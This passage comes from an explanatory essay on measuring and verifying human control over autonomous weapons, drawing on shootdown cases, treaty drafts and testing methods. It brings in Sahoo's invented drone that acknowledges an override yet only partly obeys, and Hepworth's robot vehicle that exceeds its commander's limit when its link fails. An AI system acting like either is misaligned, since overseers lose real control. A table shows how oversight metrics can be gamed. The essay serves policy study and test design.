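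The reaction to the Patriot accidents is evidence against a settled norm. After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and a similar restriction was still in place in 2017. The Defense Science Board asked for more human control of engagements. Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces changed some of their tactics, but object that nobody reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

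One proposal sets three conditions for meaningful control. Operators should (1) understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, (2) understand the situation, and (3) be able to scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them too much, and to abort an attack. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado did not meet at least the second condition, and the director in the F/A-18 case arguably did not meet the first. The Vincennes crew had the means to scrutinise the data but did not use them, so an inspector would have to test the crew as well as the equipment.

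### What accidents leave out

Shootdown investigations cover cases in which supervisors failed to stop a mistaken attack, so the catch rate (the share of false targets that supervisors reject) is zero among these cases by selection. Such cases can disprove the claim that a few minutes are always enough to catch an error, but they cannot show how often supervisors fail. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 2 of them (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The catch rate could have been anything from zero to very high, depending on how many false targets the crews rejected. If they rejected eight others that the system would have attacked, they caught 80 per cent.

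Successful interventions leave fewer records than accidents do. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, when Patriot's automatic mode misclassified aircraft but no accident followed. If Iran Air 655 had turned away while Rogers was holding his fire, his decision to wait would probably not have been formally investigated. Even a thorough inquiry has gaps. For example, investigators could not tell from the Vincennes tapes which actions the captain and his air-defence adviser took at their consoles.

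One well-documented case of people stopping a false alarm in time comes from nuclear early warning rather than air defence. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, produced false signs of a missile attack on the United States. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Borning (1987), the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, slightly less time than Rogers had. The command posts were receiving different information, which gave their staff a reason to doubt the warning. They were also not under fire, and they could cancel the alert without deciding whether to let a possible attacker come closer.

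## What can be measured when nobody can intervene after launch?

Nobody can recall a sensor-fuzed shell, whereas the staff at NORAD could cancel their alert and a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight. Once the shell leaves the gun, its veto window is zero and the crew's override time no longer matters. Any control people have over the attack comes beforehand, when they choose the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target. Even so, the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

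### What planners can record

A *loitering munition* is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. In an invented mission, an officer studies new images of four square kilometres of farmland at 9:00 and approves a search for enemy armoured vehicles. The munition takes off at 9:10, arrives at 9:20 and searches for up to an hour.

| Measure | Value in the example |
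|---|---|
| Time since a person last assessed the area | 20 minutes when the search starts, 80 when it ends |
| Search area | 4 square kilometres |
| Search duration | Up to 60 minutes |
| Permitted targets | Tanks and armoured carriers |
| Maximum number of attacks | 1 |
| Expected civilian objects | 8 vehicles at the start, 12 more arriving every hour |
| Behaviour without a link | Searches alone, then crashes into an empty field at 10:20 |

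Planners set most of these values, so an inspector can read them in the mission order. The civilian traffic figure is an estimate, so the inspector would have to ask who counted the vehicles and on what day.

The age of the last assessment largely replaces override time as the measure. Its maximum is the delay before launch plus the flight and search times, here 10 + 10 + 60 = 80 minutes. By then, 16 vehicles that the officer never saw may have driven into the area. Launching immediately after the assessment would cut the maximum by 10 minutes, and halving the search time would cut it by 30.

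### The chance of a wrong attack

Suppose the munition makes one quick pass over the eight civilian vehicles. It has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for an armoured vehicle, and it attacks anything it takes for a target. The chance that it classifies all eight correctly is 0.995 multiplied by itself eight times, so

chance of at least one wrong attack = 1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 3.9 per cent.

About 4 in 100 such missions would hit a civilian vehicle, assuming the munition does not find a real tank first and end its search early. The table changes one or more of the conditions.

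| Conditions | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| One quick pass | 8 | 3.9% |
| One quick pass over twice the area | 16 | 7.7% |
| A search of one hour | 20 | 9.5% |
| A search of one hour on market day, with three times the traffic | 60 | 26% |
| One quick pass with a 2% error rate | 8 | 15% |

The market raises the chance of a wrong attack more than doubling the area does, although the weapon and the order are the same. A rule that limits only area and duration would not account for this increase. Planners can also start with the highest risk they will accept and calculate how many civilian vehicles the munition may examine. To keep the chance of a wrong attack below 1 per cent, this munition may examine only two.

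A manufacturer's error rate means little unless it is clear whether it applies to each vehicle or each look. If a munition with a 0.5 per cent error rate passes over the same eight vehicles six times in an hour, the chance of at least one error is about 4 per cent if the rate applies to each vehicle, but 21 per cent if it applies to each of the 48 looks. The 21 per cent figure is an overestimate if a vehicle that looks harmless on the first pass usually looks harmless on the next five.

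The weak point of this calculation is that multiplying the chances assumes errors are independent, and they probably are not. The same camera views all eight vehicles in the same light and dust, and the same software classifies them. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 per cent in nine missions out of ten, and 4.1 per cent in the tenth, when dust hangs over the road. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a wrong attack is 0.8 per cent on a clear day and 28 per cent on a dusty one. An officer who launches into the dust and relies on the average of 4 per cent underestimates the risk by a factor of seven.

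Shared errors also matter more when a force launches many munitions. In the extreme case, the software gets either all eight vehicles right or all eight wrong. The chance of a wrong attack then falls from 3.9 to 0.5 per cent, but eight munitions could destroy all eight vehicles. A cap on the number of attacks limits this damage but does not prevent the first mistake.

The formula also leaves out harm from correct classifications. It counts no error when a munition hits a real tank beside a full school bus, so planners need a separate estimate of how many people are near likely targets.

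### When the link fails

Many drones have a radio link, and their operators can intervene until jamming or terrain cuts it. The drone's behavior then depends on a setting that somebody chose before the flight.

| Setting | After the link fails | Last human decision about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The drone returns, lands or destroys itself | No attack follows |
| Finish | The drone flies on towards the target that the operator selected | The choice of that target, usually seconds before impact |
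| Search | The drone attacks any object that fits its target description | The choice of area and target type, perhaps an hour or more before impact |

Drones in Ukraine mostly use autonomy in ways that resemble the "finish" setting. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that full autonomy is still rare there. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone in its last seconds of flight. With this *terminal guidance*, an operator typically marks a vehicle on the video, and the software keeps steering towards it if the picture breaks up.

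The time without supervision is easy to estimate. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can intervene for the last 20 seconds. A car driving at 50 km/h covers almost 280 metres in that time, so it could pull up beside the target, or the software could lose the target and start following the car. Testers could measure how often the software switches to another vehicle. For a drone that finishes attacks after losing its link, this rate matters more than how well the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

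The UN experts' text similarly distinguishes finishing an attack from searching for a target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system picks objects within it, the text covers the system. The text therefore seems to exclude a drone that can only finish an attack on a tank chosen by its operator, but it covers a drone that can search for any tank, whatever setting its crew uses.

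An operator's delay in deciding can have the same effect as a broken communications link. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a drone that predicts an enemy vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests permission to strike, receives no answer and fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The drone was set to fire if it received no reply, and an inspector can find such a setting without timing operators.

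### What armed forces use in 2026

With older weapons that pick their own targets, such as the Harpy and sensor-fuzed shells, the human decision about the target ends at launch. It is much harder to establish how often newer drones attack without a person choosing the target. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, and Reuters mentions alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but neither identifies an individual attack.

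Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, doubt that anyone could easily name a fully autonomous weapon that a force has successfully deployed. They seem to mean a machine that roams a wide battlefield unsupervised for long periods, which would exclude the shells and perhaps the Harpy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, and the rest is about missing evidence. Anews reports that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

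The best-described new system in Ukraine is the Octopus, an interceptor drone that destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief calls it supervised and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But it also writes that such a system can fire within fractions of a second. A supervisor cannot veto an individual interception that quickly and can at most switch the system off before the next one, so the human is on the loop for the raid as a whole but out of the loop for each shot. Incoming drones are easier to distinguish from civilian objects than lorries are, though falling debris can still hurt people below.

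Ukraine's targeting software, Avengers, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people still validate the targets and assign the weapons. The country's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield. In the near term, they would fly drones from anywhere in the country, which makes the link between operator and drone more important. The ultimate goal is full autonomy, according to The Cipher Brief, so the share of attacks in which human decision-making ends at launch may grow.

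### Limits on area, duration and scale

The UN experts' 2023 report already recommended limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law (2026) contains the most demanding version of these limits. The table compares it with the UN draft of December 2025 and the American directive.

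| Limit | ICRC | UN draft | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Limited | A defined perimeter | The area the commander intended |
| Duration | Limited | Limited | The time the commander intended |
| Scale | Limited | A restricted number of engagements | No cap on attacks |
| Means of stopping | Intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | The weapon ends the engagement or seeks further input |

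None of the three sets a numerical limit on kilometres, hours or attacks, and neither does the UN text of September 2026. The directive does the most to attach a consequence to exceeding a limit, because a weapon without a communications link cannot seek further input and so has to stop when it reaches the limit of its time or area. But the commander decides both limits, and could allow a whole province for a week.

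The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This threshold of zero rules out the farmland mission, with its eight vehicles, however low the error rate. Trabucco considers the condition more realistic in places such as most of the sea, deserts and forests. An army fighting in populated areas would have to give up these weapons or use ones that a person can stop.

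The ICRC also wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to ban autonomous attacks on people. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. Better recognition software would not prevent this strike, because the weapon identifies the bus correctly. An earlier GGE on LAWS draft would have restricted these weapons to "military objects", a looser limit because it can include a bus full of soldiers. The ICRC complained in August 2026 that the newer draft no longer contained this restriction.

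### Control over the weapon's whole life

Others share DiNapoli's objection to focusing on the final decision. A three-part series in *International Law Studies*, summarised in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, treats human control as a chain of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the interface. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set its area, targets and time. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its attacks, but in some ways they have the least control. A commander's limits can therefore provide more control than a last-minute intervention.

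The farmland mission supports this. The developers largely determine the 0.5 per cent, and the commander determines how many vehicles the munition will meet. Without a link, the operator can do nothing after launch. Halving either the percentage or the number of vehicles roughly halves the risk, a larger reduction than many supervisors achieve in the experiments on catch rates.

In the same example, the developers know the error rate but not the traffic at 9:20, while the commander may know the traffic but have only a brochure's figure for the error rate. Even if both work carefully, a 26 per cent risk can remain on market day unless somebody combines the two figures before launch. If the developers trained the software on another country's vehicles, even the error rate may be wrong. Just Security's summary warns against assuming control that may not exist in practice, and calls for states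 to specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. An inspector could ask for the name of the person who approved the combined figure.

The UN text also contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, according to the chair's summary in the UN transcript. These measures can supplement a veto, but whether they can replace one depends on how much can change between the commander's decision and the impact.

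### Commanding a machine in advance

Some authors want to replace the idea of control with command. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an *advance control directive* for weapons, based on the *advance care directive* in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before an operation, the people with authority would decide with experts, and without time pressure, which actions the system may take in which circumstances.

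The method's main advantage is that it lets people think at their own speed. Planners could watch a simulation of a very fast system in slow motion and go through its decisions one at a time. For a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks, they could speed the simulation up. The method produces an explicit contract that investigators can compare with events after an incident. Devitt doesn't specify which limits the contract should contain, but the seven measures in the mission table would be an obvious start.

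The medical comparison does not hold after launch. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient's directive does not fit the case, but nobody is in a position to do the same for a munition. Devitt herself leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

Hepworth and colleagues base their version on *mission command*, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving the method to them. They argue that control through a constant link is brittle because an enemy will try to disrupt it, while a machine with delegated authority can carry on without one. In their fictional example, a robotic vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's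 message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative expected of a good soldier. That is probably right for an ambulance, where stopping could kill the patient, but the same rule would be dangerous in a munition, which usually kills nobody by stopping. A loitering munition that may extend its search by 7 per cent whenever it cannot reach its commander has no real time limit, and jamming would loosen its limits just when nobody can watch it. Directive 3000.09 would require it to end the engagement. The UN draft of December 2025 was also meant to prevent systems from significantly changing their mission parameters without a person's intervention. Türkiye's statement on the final text defends only autonomous functions *within* parameters that a person authorised earlier.

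Control through commands given before launch can be measured if the commands set hard limits. Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, and accept that its actions may not always be predictable. Investigators can check a constraint such as "no attack after 10:20" against the log, but would find it much harder to check an instruction to respect the commander's intent.

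### What a plan cannot foresee

The main objection is that a plan cannot respond to changes after launch. Just Security's summary concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and that testing cannot predict every outcome.

The size of the problem depends on the target and on the age of the assessment. Suppose the farmland order also allowed attacks on a bus that soldiers were using at 9:00. If they keep such a bus for three hours on average, and may hand it back at any moment, the chance that it is civilian again is 11 per cent when the search starts at 9:20 and 36 per cent by 10:20. A tank hardly ever becomes a civilian vehicle, so the same 80 minutes matter much less for it, although civilians can walk past either vehicle within a minute.

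Gunners cannot recall an ordinary shell either, as defenders can point out, but a person chooses where the shell will land, and it gets there within a minute or two. The munition selects its target up to 80 minutes after anyone last looked. The two cases would be much more alike if planners cut the search to five minutes and launched from nearby immediately after checking the images.

Planners can also give the munition conditions for calling off the attack, for example if it detects more than three vehicles or any person on foot. On market day this would probably prevent most attacks. These conditions cover only changes that planners anticipated, and they depend on the same camera and software that may misidentify the target. If dust causes the software to mistake a tractor for a tank, it may also miss the farmer standing next to it.

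## Could these measures be tested, enforced and verified?

Somebody has to show that human control over a weapon works, whether people exercise it through a veto or through limits set before launch. The best evidence that a veto works would come from an exercise in which testers plant wrong targets without warning and count how many the crew stops.

Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe X-ray machines that insert pictures of threats into routine screening and then tell screeners whether they found or missed them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that many results from the American version of this programme never reached headquarters, partly because of incompatible software. In a separate programme, role players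 carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The screening agency concluded that its results from these tests probably overstated how well screeners performed, and hired a contractor to check them independently.

A test of a weapon crew would need the people, the console and the software version that the force will use in war. Targets should arrive at the rate of the busiest day, and shifts should be long enough for operators to get bored. Testers should plant errors that resemble known ones, such as a school that an old file lists as a barracks, or a radar display that is wrong by 100 degrees. They should note whether any information within the operator's reach contradicts each error. If none does, a miss is stronger evidence of a problem with the console than with the operator.

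Testers would record the veto window, the time of any veto and the length of the queue for every target. They would periodically freeze the exercise to find out what the operator knows. At the end, they would calculate the catch rate and the share of correct attacks that the crew stopped.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems of all kinds, would count human oversight as a safeguard only after it has been tested with planted errors and a realistic workload. Such tests may be years away for weapons. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, calls meaningful human control "not yet a validated interface" and schedules trials of override and abort mechanisms with real operators for 2029 and 2030.

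### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose testers plant 60 errors and the crew catches all of them. A crew with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would still have about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 5 per cent. Srivastava uses a stricter convention, which puts the limit at 6 per cent.

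The table shows how much work a lower limit would take. It assumes that one target in a hundred is wrong and that an operator spends 70 per cent of each hour on 45-second reviews, which allows 56 reviews an hour.

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate that testers cannot rule out | Targets to review | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2,000 | 36 |
| 60 | 5% | 6,000 | 107 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 536 |

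Real crews will miss some errors, which makes the estimate less precise. If a crew catches 42 of the 60, its catch rate in the test is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 57 to 81 per cent. If testers split the 60 errors among ten crews, with six each, they would learn something about the force as a whole but very little about any one crew. The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so a crew that catches 60 mislabelled tractors may still miss a mislabelled school.

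Planting errors more often would save time, but it would overstate the crew's ability to catch them, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Good targeting software may err even less often than the one time in a hundred assumed here. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs needed millions of trials to study how people search for extremely rare items, and found that people were highly prone to miss them.

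One solution is to make planted errors a permanent part of everyday work, as airports do, so that the test and the job have the same error rate. The research centre CREST reports that planted threats also keep screeners searching, so the test itself improves their performance. Software that proposes targets could use the same method if it reliably blocked every planted target before anyone could strike it. Because a failure of that block could kill people, planted targets should have coordinates in an empty sea or a training range, and the operator should not see those coordinates. The method is unsafe for a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it, because a missed error would lead to a real attack.

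Exercises also leave out most of what makes combat hard. Nobody shoots at the crew, mistakenly stopping a valid attack leads to no deaths, and people who know they are in an exercise expect tricks. The crew of the Vincennes misidentified the airliner during a gun battle. A poor result in an exercise is therefore more informative than a good one, because a crew that misses half of the planted errors there is unlikely to do better under fire.

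### How to meet the numbers without control

A force that has to report these measures can satisfy each of them while its operators control nothing.

| Measure | A way to meet it without control | A check that could expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Override margin | Operators sit idle until a compulsory delay ends | Compare catch rates with and without the delay |
| Supervision depth | The console has live video that nobody watches | Show footage of the wrong place and see who approves the strike |
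| Target presentation rate | Ten buildings count as one target, or idle staff count as reviewers | Compare the number of objects hit with the reviewers' log-ins |
| Veto rate | Operators reject targets at random to fill a quota | Calculate what share of the rejected targets were wrong |
| Catch rate | Commanders plant obvious errors or warn the crew | Let outsiders choose the errors and the day |

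A unit can fall into some of these tricks without bad intentions. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza. In those reports, one anonymous source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and another described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues add that an operator who wrongly overrides the software can expect personal blame, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the software. If the reports are accurate, such a unit could have a long veto window and good video and still approve almost every target. An auditor should therefore ask what operators get promoted for.

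Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that testing can itself weaken human control. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a correct label whenever the object is next to something that looks like a school bus. When the developers remove this distracting detail from the display, the testers agree with the software more often and accuracy rises. Each such change makes it easier for the operator to accept the machine's judgement, but this one would do harm if the object next to the target really were a school bus. Testers can guard against this by planting errors that only the removed detail would reveal, and by repeating the test after every change to the display.

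The measures are harder to cheat together than separately, as long as a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for how well a state understands a weapon, predicts it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it. With equal weights, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 80 per cent. The study found no published basis for the relative weights. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, instead sets the overall score equal to the lowest of its six components, so the same weapon would score zero if ability to override were one of them. Using the lowest score is better for supervision, because an operator who lacks either time or information cannot stop a wrong attack except by luck.

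Sahoo also suggests sending a system small, harmless corrections that it cannot distinguish from ordinary commands, to see whether it still obeys. In the paper's invented example, a surveillance drone acknowledges an order to ignore a false target but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. A test that stopped timing at the acknowledgement would record a quick and successful override, so testers should stop timing only when the weapon's behaviour has changed.

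### What the logs must contain

Most of these checks depend on records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for civilian software agents, distinguishes logs, which contain whatever a program writes down, from audit records, which have rules about who keeps them, who may read them and how to protect them from changes. It also lists what the record of a human decision should contain: the person's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, its time and any modifications.

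A record of supervision over a weapon needs more than this:

- the times of the first cue, of the last moment at which a veto would have worked, of any command and of its effect;
- what the operator opened on the screen, and for how long;
- how many other targets were waiting;
- every proposal that the operator rejected, as well as those approved;
- the software version and the settings, including what the weapon does if it loses its link;
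- what investigators later found at the place of the attack.

Without records of rejected proposals, nobody can calculate a catch rate or tell a careful operator from one who approves everything. Armies may be tempted to delete these records because no attack followed. The record should also show which object the operator checked. Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and singling out the actual person or object. If an auditor finds a timestamp for the final click but nothing for the first three steps, there is reason to investigate.

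The software version matters because a test result may not hold after an update. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to register the exact state of a weapon's software and tie its legal review to that state. A later check would detect any change, which would end or narrow the authorisation. Srivastava would match the response to the size of the update, so that a minor update requires a new test and a major one cancels the old result. These rules do not cover a long series of small patches, which could add up to a different weapon without triggering a new test. An army could close this gap by also requiring a new test after a fixed number of months.

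### One threshold or many?

A single threshold, such as the proposed five-second minimum, is easy to understand, and a state cannot lower it unnoticed for a weapon it favours. But Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that any uniform standard will be too loose for some weapons or too strict for others. For example, always accepting planning before launch as enough control would allow a munition to search for hours among civilians, while always requiring a person to choose the target would force navies to switch off guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

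Their alternative starts from the person's role. The person should prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, be accountable for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. By default, a person would have to choose every target, but states could agree on exceptions, which the table summarises.

| Situation | Least control allowed |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception | A person chooses the target, perhaps from a list |
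| Planned attack on a known target | A person approves, after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles where no civilians are present, as on the high seas | A person approves |
| Defence against objects such as incoming rockets | A person can veto |
| Attack without further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the area and time are extremely narrow |

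Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, which is a reason for stricter control. Armed forces can draw such distinctions themselves, as Britain did with its Brimstone missile. An early version searched for targets on its own within an area the operator had designated. That was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force sought a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

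The scheme specifies the kind of control but not how much. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto for missile defence and reject full autonomy almost everywhere, but a missile defence with a negative override margin belongs in the bottom row of the table. States would then have to ban a defence that hardly anyone objects to or, as seems more honest, admit that they allow it for other reasons, such as the kind of target and the narrow space around a ship.

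Other definitions of meaningful human control are more like checklists. SIPRI (2020), in a study with the ICRC, asks who should exercise control over what, when and how. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists awareness, the choice of weapon, control over the context, predictability and accountability. It counts automation bias as a failure of awareness. Such lists help testers decide what to examine, but an inspector can tick "awareness" after a one-hour briefing because the list sets no minimum score for it.

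A formula can also vary the threshold by target. In the study of cyber weapons, more civilian targets require a higher score. A hypothetical well-run system that scores 0.91 fails for hospitals and power grids, which require 0.98, but passes for somewhat less civilian targets. The formula lets others challenge the reasoning behind a threshold, but its weights are not precise enough to justify two decimal places.

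Whoever sets a variable threshold can set it too low. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the American directive lets senior officials override its policy, so a weapon that fails a review today could pass later. They want states to announce each exception to other states and give reasons. If the announcement also included the required margin and catch rate, other states would at least know what to ask for in an inspection.

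### Can one state check another?

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will attack under remote control or by itself, because the same drone can do both and the difference may be a software setting. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers inspections of the code hopeless, because armed forces would find them too intrusive and could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A US government commission on AI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

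The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann want to check attacks after they happen. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) sets out their scheme, which Altmann later updated. The scheme uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

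1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash of this record with the time of the attack command.
3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also stores the time at which the weapon fired.
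4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the organisation requests some of the recordings, at random or on suspicion, and checks that they match the codes.

If the weapon fired before the command, or never received the code, the attack was not under the control the state claims. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty duty that applies to the use of force rather than to particular machines, and the scheme fits such a duty. With small additions, the scheme could also supply the measures discussed here. The recording would have to start at the first cue, which may come well before the operator selects a target, and include the queue length.

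A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true. A state could let software choose the targets and pay someone to press the button each time. The video would show a hand on the controls and the hash would match, though planted errors would expose this person. A state could also use weapons it never registered. Altmann calls for systematic study of cheating and is unsure whether states will hand over original recordings.

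Secrecy is another obstacle. Altmann expects that recordings could be released without affecting the fighting after a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. That may be long enough to protect a unit's position, but wars can last for years, and a video also reveals how well a sensor sees, which stays useful to an enemy for much longer. A state might prefer to show recordings only to a few trusted inspectors, or to release only the times and the operator's actions. The second option would let inspectors calculate override margins but not judge whether the target was a school.

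Inspectors may see a drone with an abort button and a working radio link to its operator, but in war the enemy jams the radio or the crew switches it off to avoid detection. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomy is attractive partly because it lets weapons operate without a link and eases staff shortages, so a force has reasons to leave the button unattended. The second glass box helps with weapons that wait for a command, since it can hold the code only if the link worked around the time of the attack. A weapon that attacks unless someone stops it receives no command to record, so its box would need to log a regular signal from the console. That signal would show that the radio worked but could not confirm that anyone was watching the screen.

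Outsiders can gather some evidence of whether a person controlled an attack without the state's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage, swarms too large for the available operators, and clues in crashed drones. A drone probably attacked without human control if it cannot receive remote commands, but probably not if it lacks a chip for AI software. However, a swarm may be following preprogrammed routes, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. None of these clues shows how well a person supervised the attack.

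A treaty can succeed despite weak verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect some rules without oversight, including the ban on blinding lasers. Limits on autonomous attack would be harder to enforce, because it offers larger military advantages and violations are easier to hide.

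### Should anyone measure control at all?

Governments could use these measures to make token supervision look respectable. A minister could tell parliament that every crew has a positive override margin and 100 per cent of its training certificates, and the questions might stop there. Davidovic fears that "pretend human control" will distract from better remedies, including not using AI for some tasks. The danger is real, but vague promises already give governments the same cover, and nobody can refute them. A published catch rate of 40 per cent would embarrass a government in a way that a promise of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could not. Publishing the measures helps only if governments have to include poor results and if a failed test has a consequence, such as the government losing the right to cite the veto as a safeguard.

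Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues against the veto itself in an essay for the Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and an operator must decide whether a particular white van is dangerous. Santoro argues that software can learn any clues regular enough to guide a person, and that when a situation is too new for the software, a frightened and tired person will hardly do better. He concludes that commanders should decide in advance how many missed threats and civilian deaths they will risk, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

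Santoro is probably right about an operator who has only the system's own data, but the argument is weaker if the operator has an independent source, such as a soldier who can see children getting into the van. A test could show which case applies. The trusting operator in the earlier example stopped 30 of 100 wrong attacks and 57 of 900 right ones. This operator improves the outcome if a wrong attack does at least 1.9 times as much harm as stopping a right one. Otherwise, the software does better alone. Davidovic agrees that whether an operator helps is a matter of fact, and that safety cannot justify keeping a person who makes the results worse.

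Tests also need to measure how quickly operators notice a general failure. If an update raises the error rate from 1 in 200 attacks to 1 in 20, and the operators notice after the third wrong attack, the system will on average have carried out 60 attacks after the update by then. Testers could plant such a change in an exercise and count the attacks until somebody halts the system.

Officers may object more to the delay than to the numbers. Altmann, who wants a ban, concedes that against an equally capable enemy, the seconds lost to communication and human reaction can mean losing the target or one's own weapons. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, but would make even these wait for a human decision for as long as safety allows. In the opening example, the battery can launch at second 24. If an interceptor launched at second 30 would still hit the missile,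 waiting until then would lengthen the veto window from 20 to 26 seconds, but the battery may not have time for a second shot if the first misses.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time that the situation imposes, such as the less than 30 minutes between a nuclear launch and its impact, from one that commanders create by demanding more targets. Measurement would cause little military disadvantage in the second case, where a target such as a building will still be there in ten minutes. Even in the first case, faster software may not give people more time to decide, because they need some of the minutes it saves to check whether its warning is real. In a fast fight between armed vehicles, waiting is still a disadvantage, and a state that accepts it may lose some of those fights. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained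 autonomy outweigh its military benefits, but this is a judgement about whole wars and does not reduce the danger to a crew that fires second.

No test can settle whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a moral agent must make that decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Davidovic sees no moral difference between choosing to attack one fighter based on some evidence and ordering a weapon to attack everyone in an area against whom the evidence is equally good. Better catch rates would not change either view, because the two sides disagree even about a machine that makes no mistakes.

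Measurement is still relevant to this dispute, because anyone who thinks a person must decide needs to know whether a person did. An operator who approves 100 targets in an hour without opening a file has not made 100 moral decisions. Setting the thresholds is also a moral choice. Testers can report that a crew may be failing to catch up to 5 per cent of the wrong attacks, but somebody else has to decide whether that is too many.
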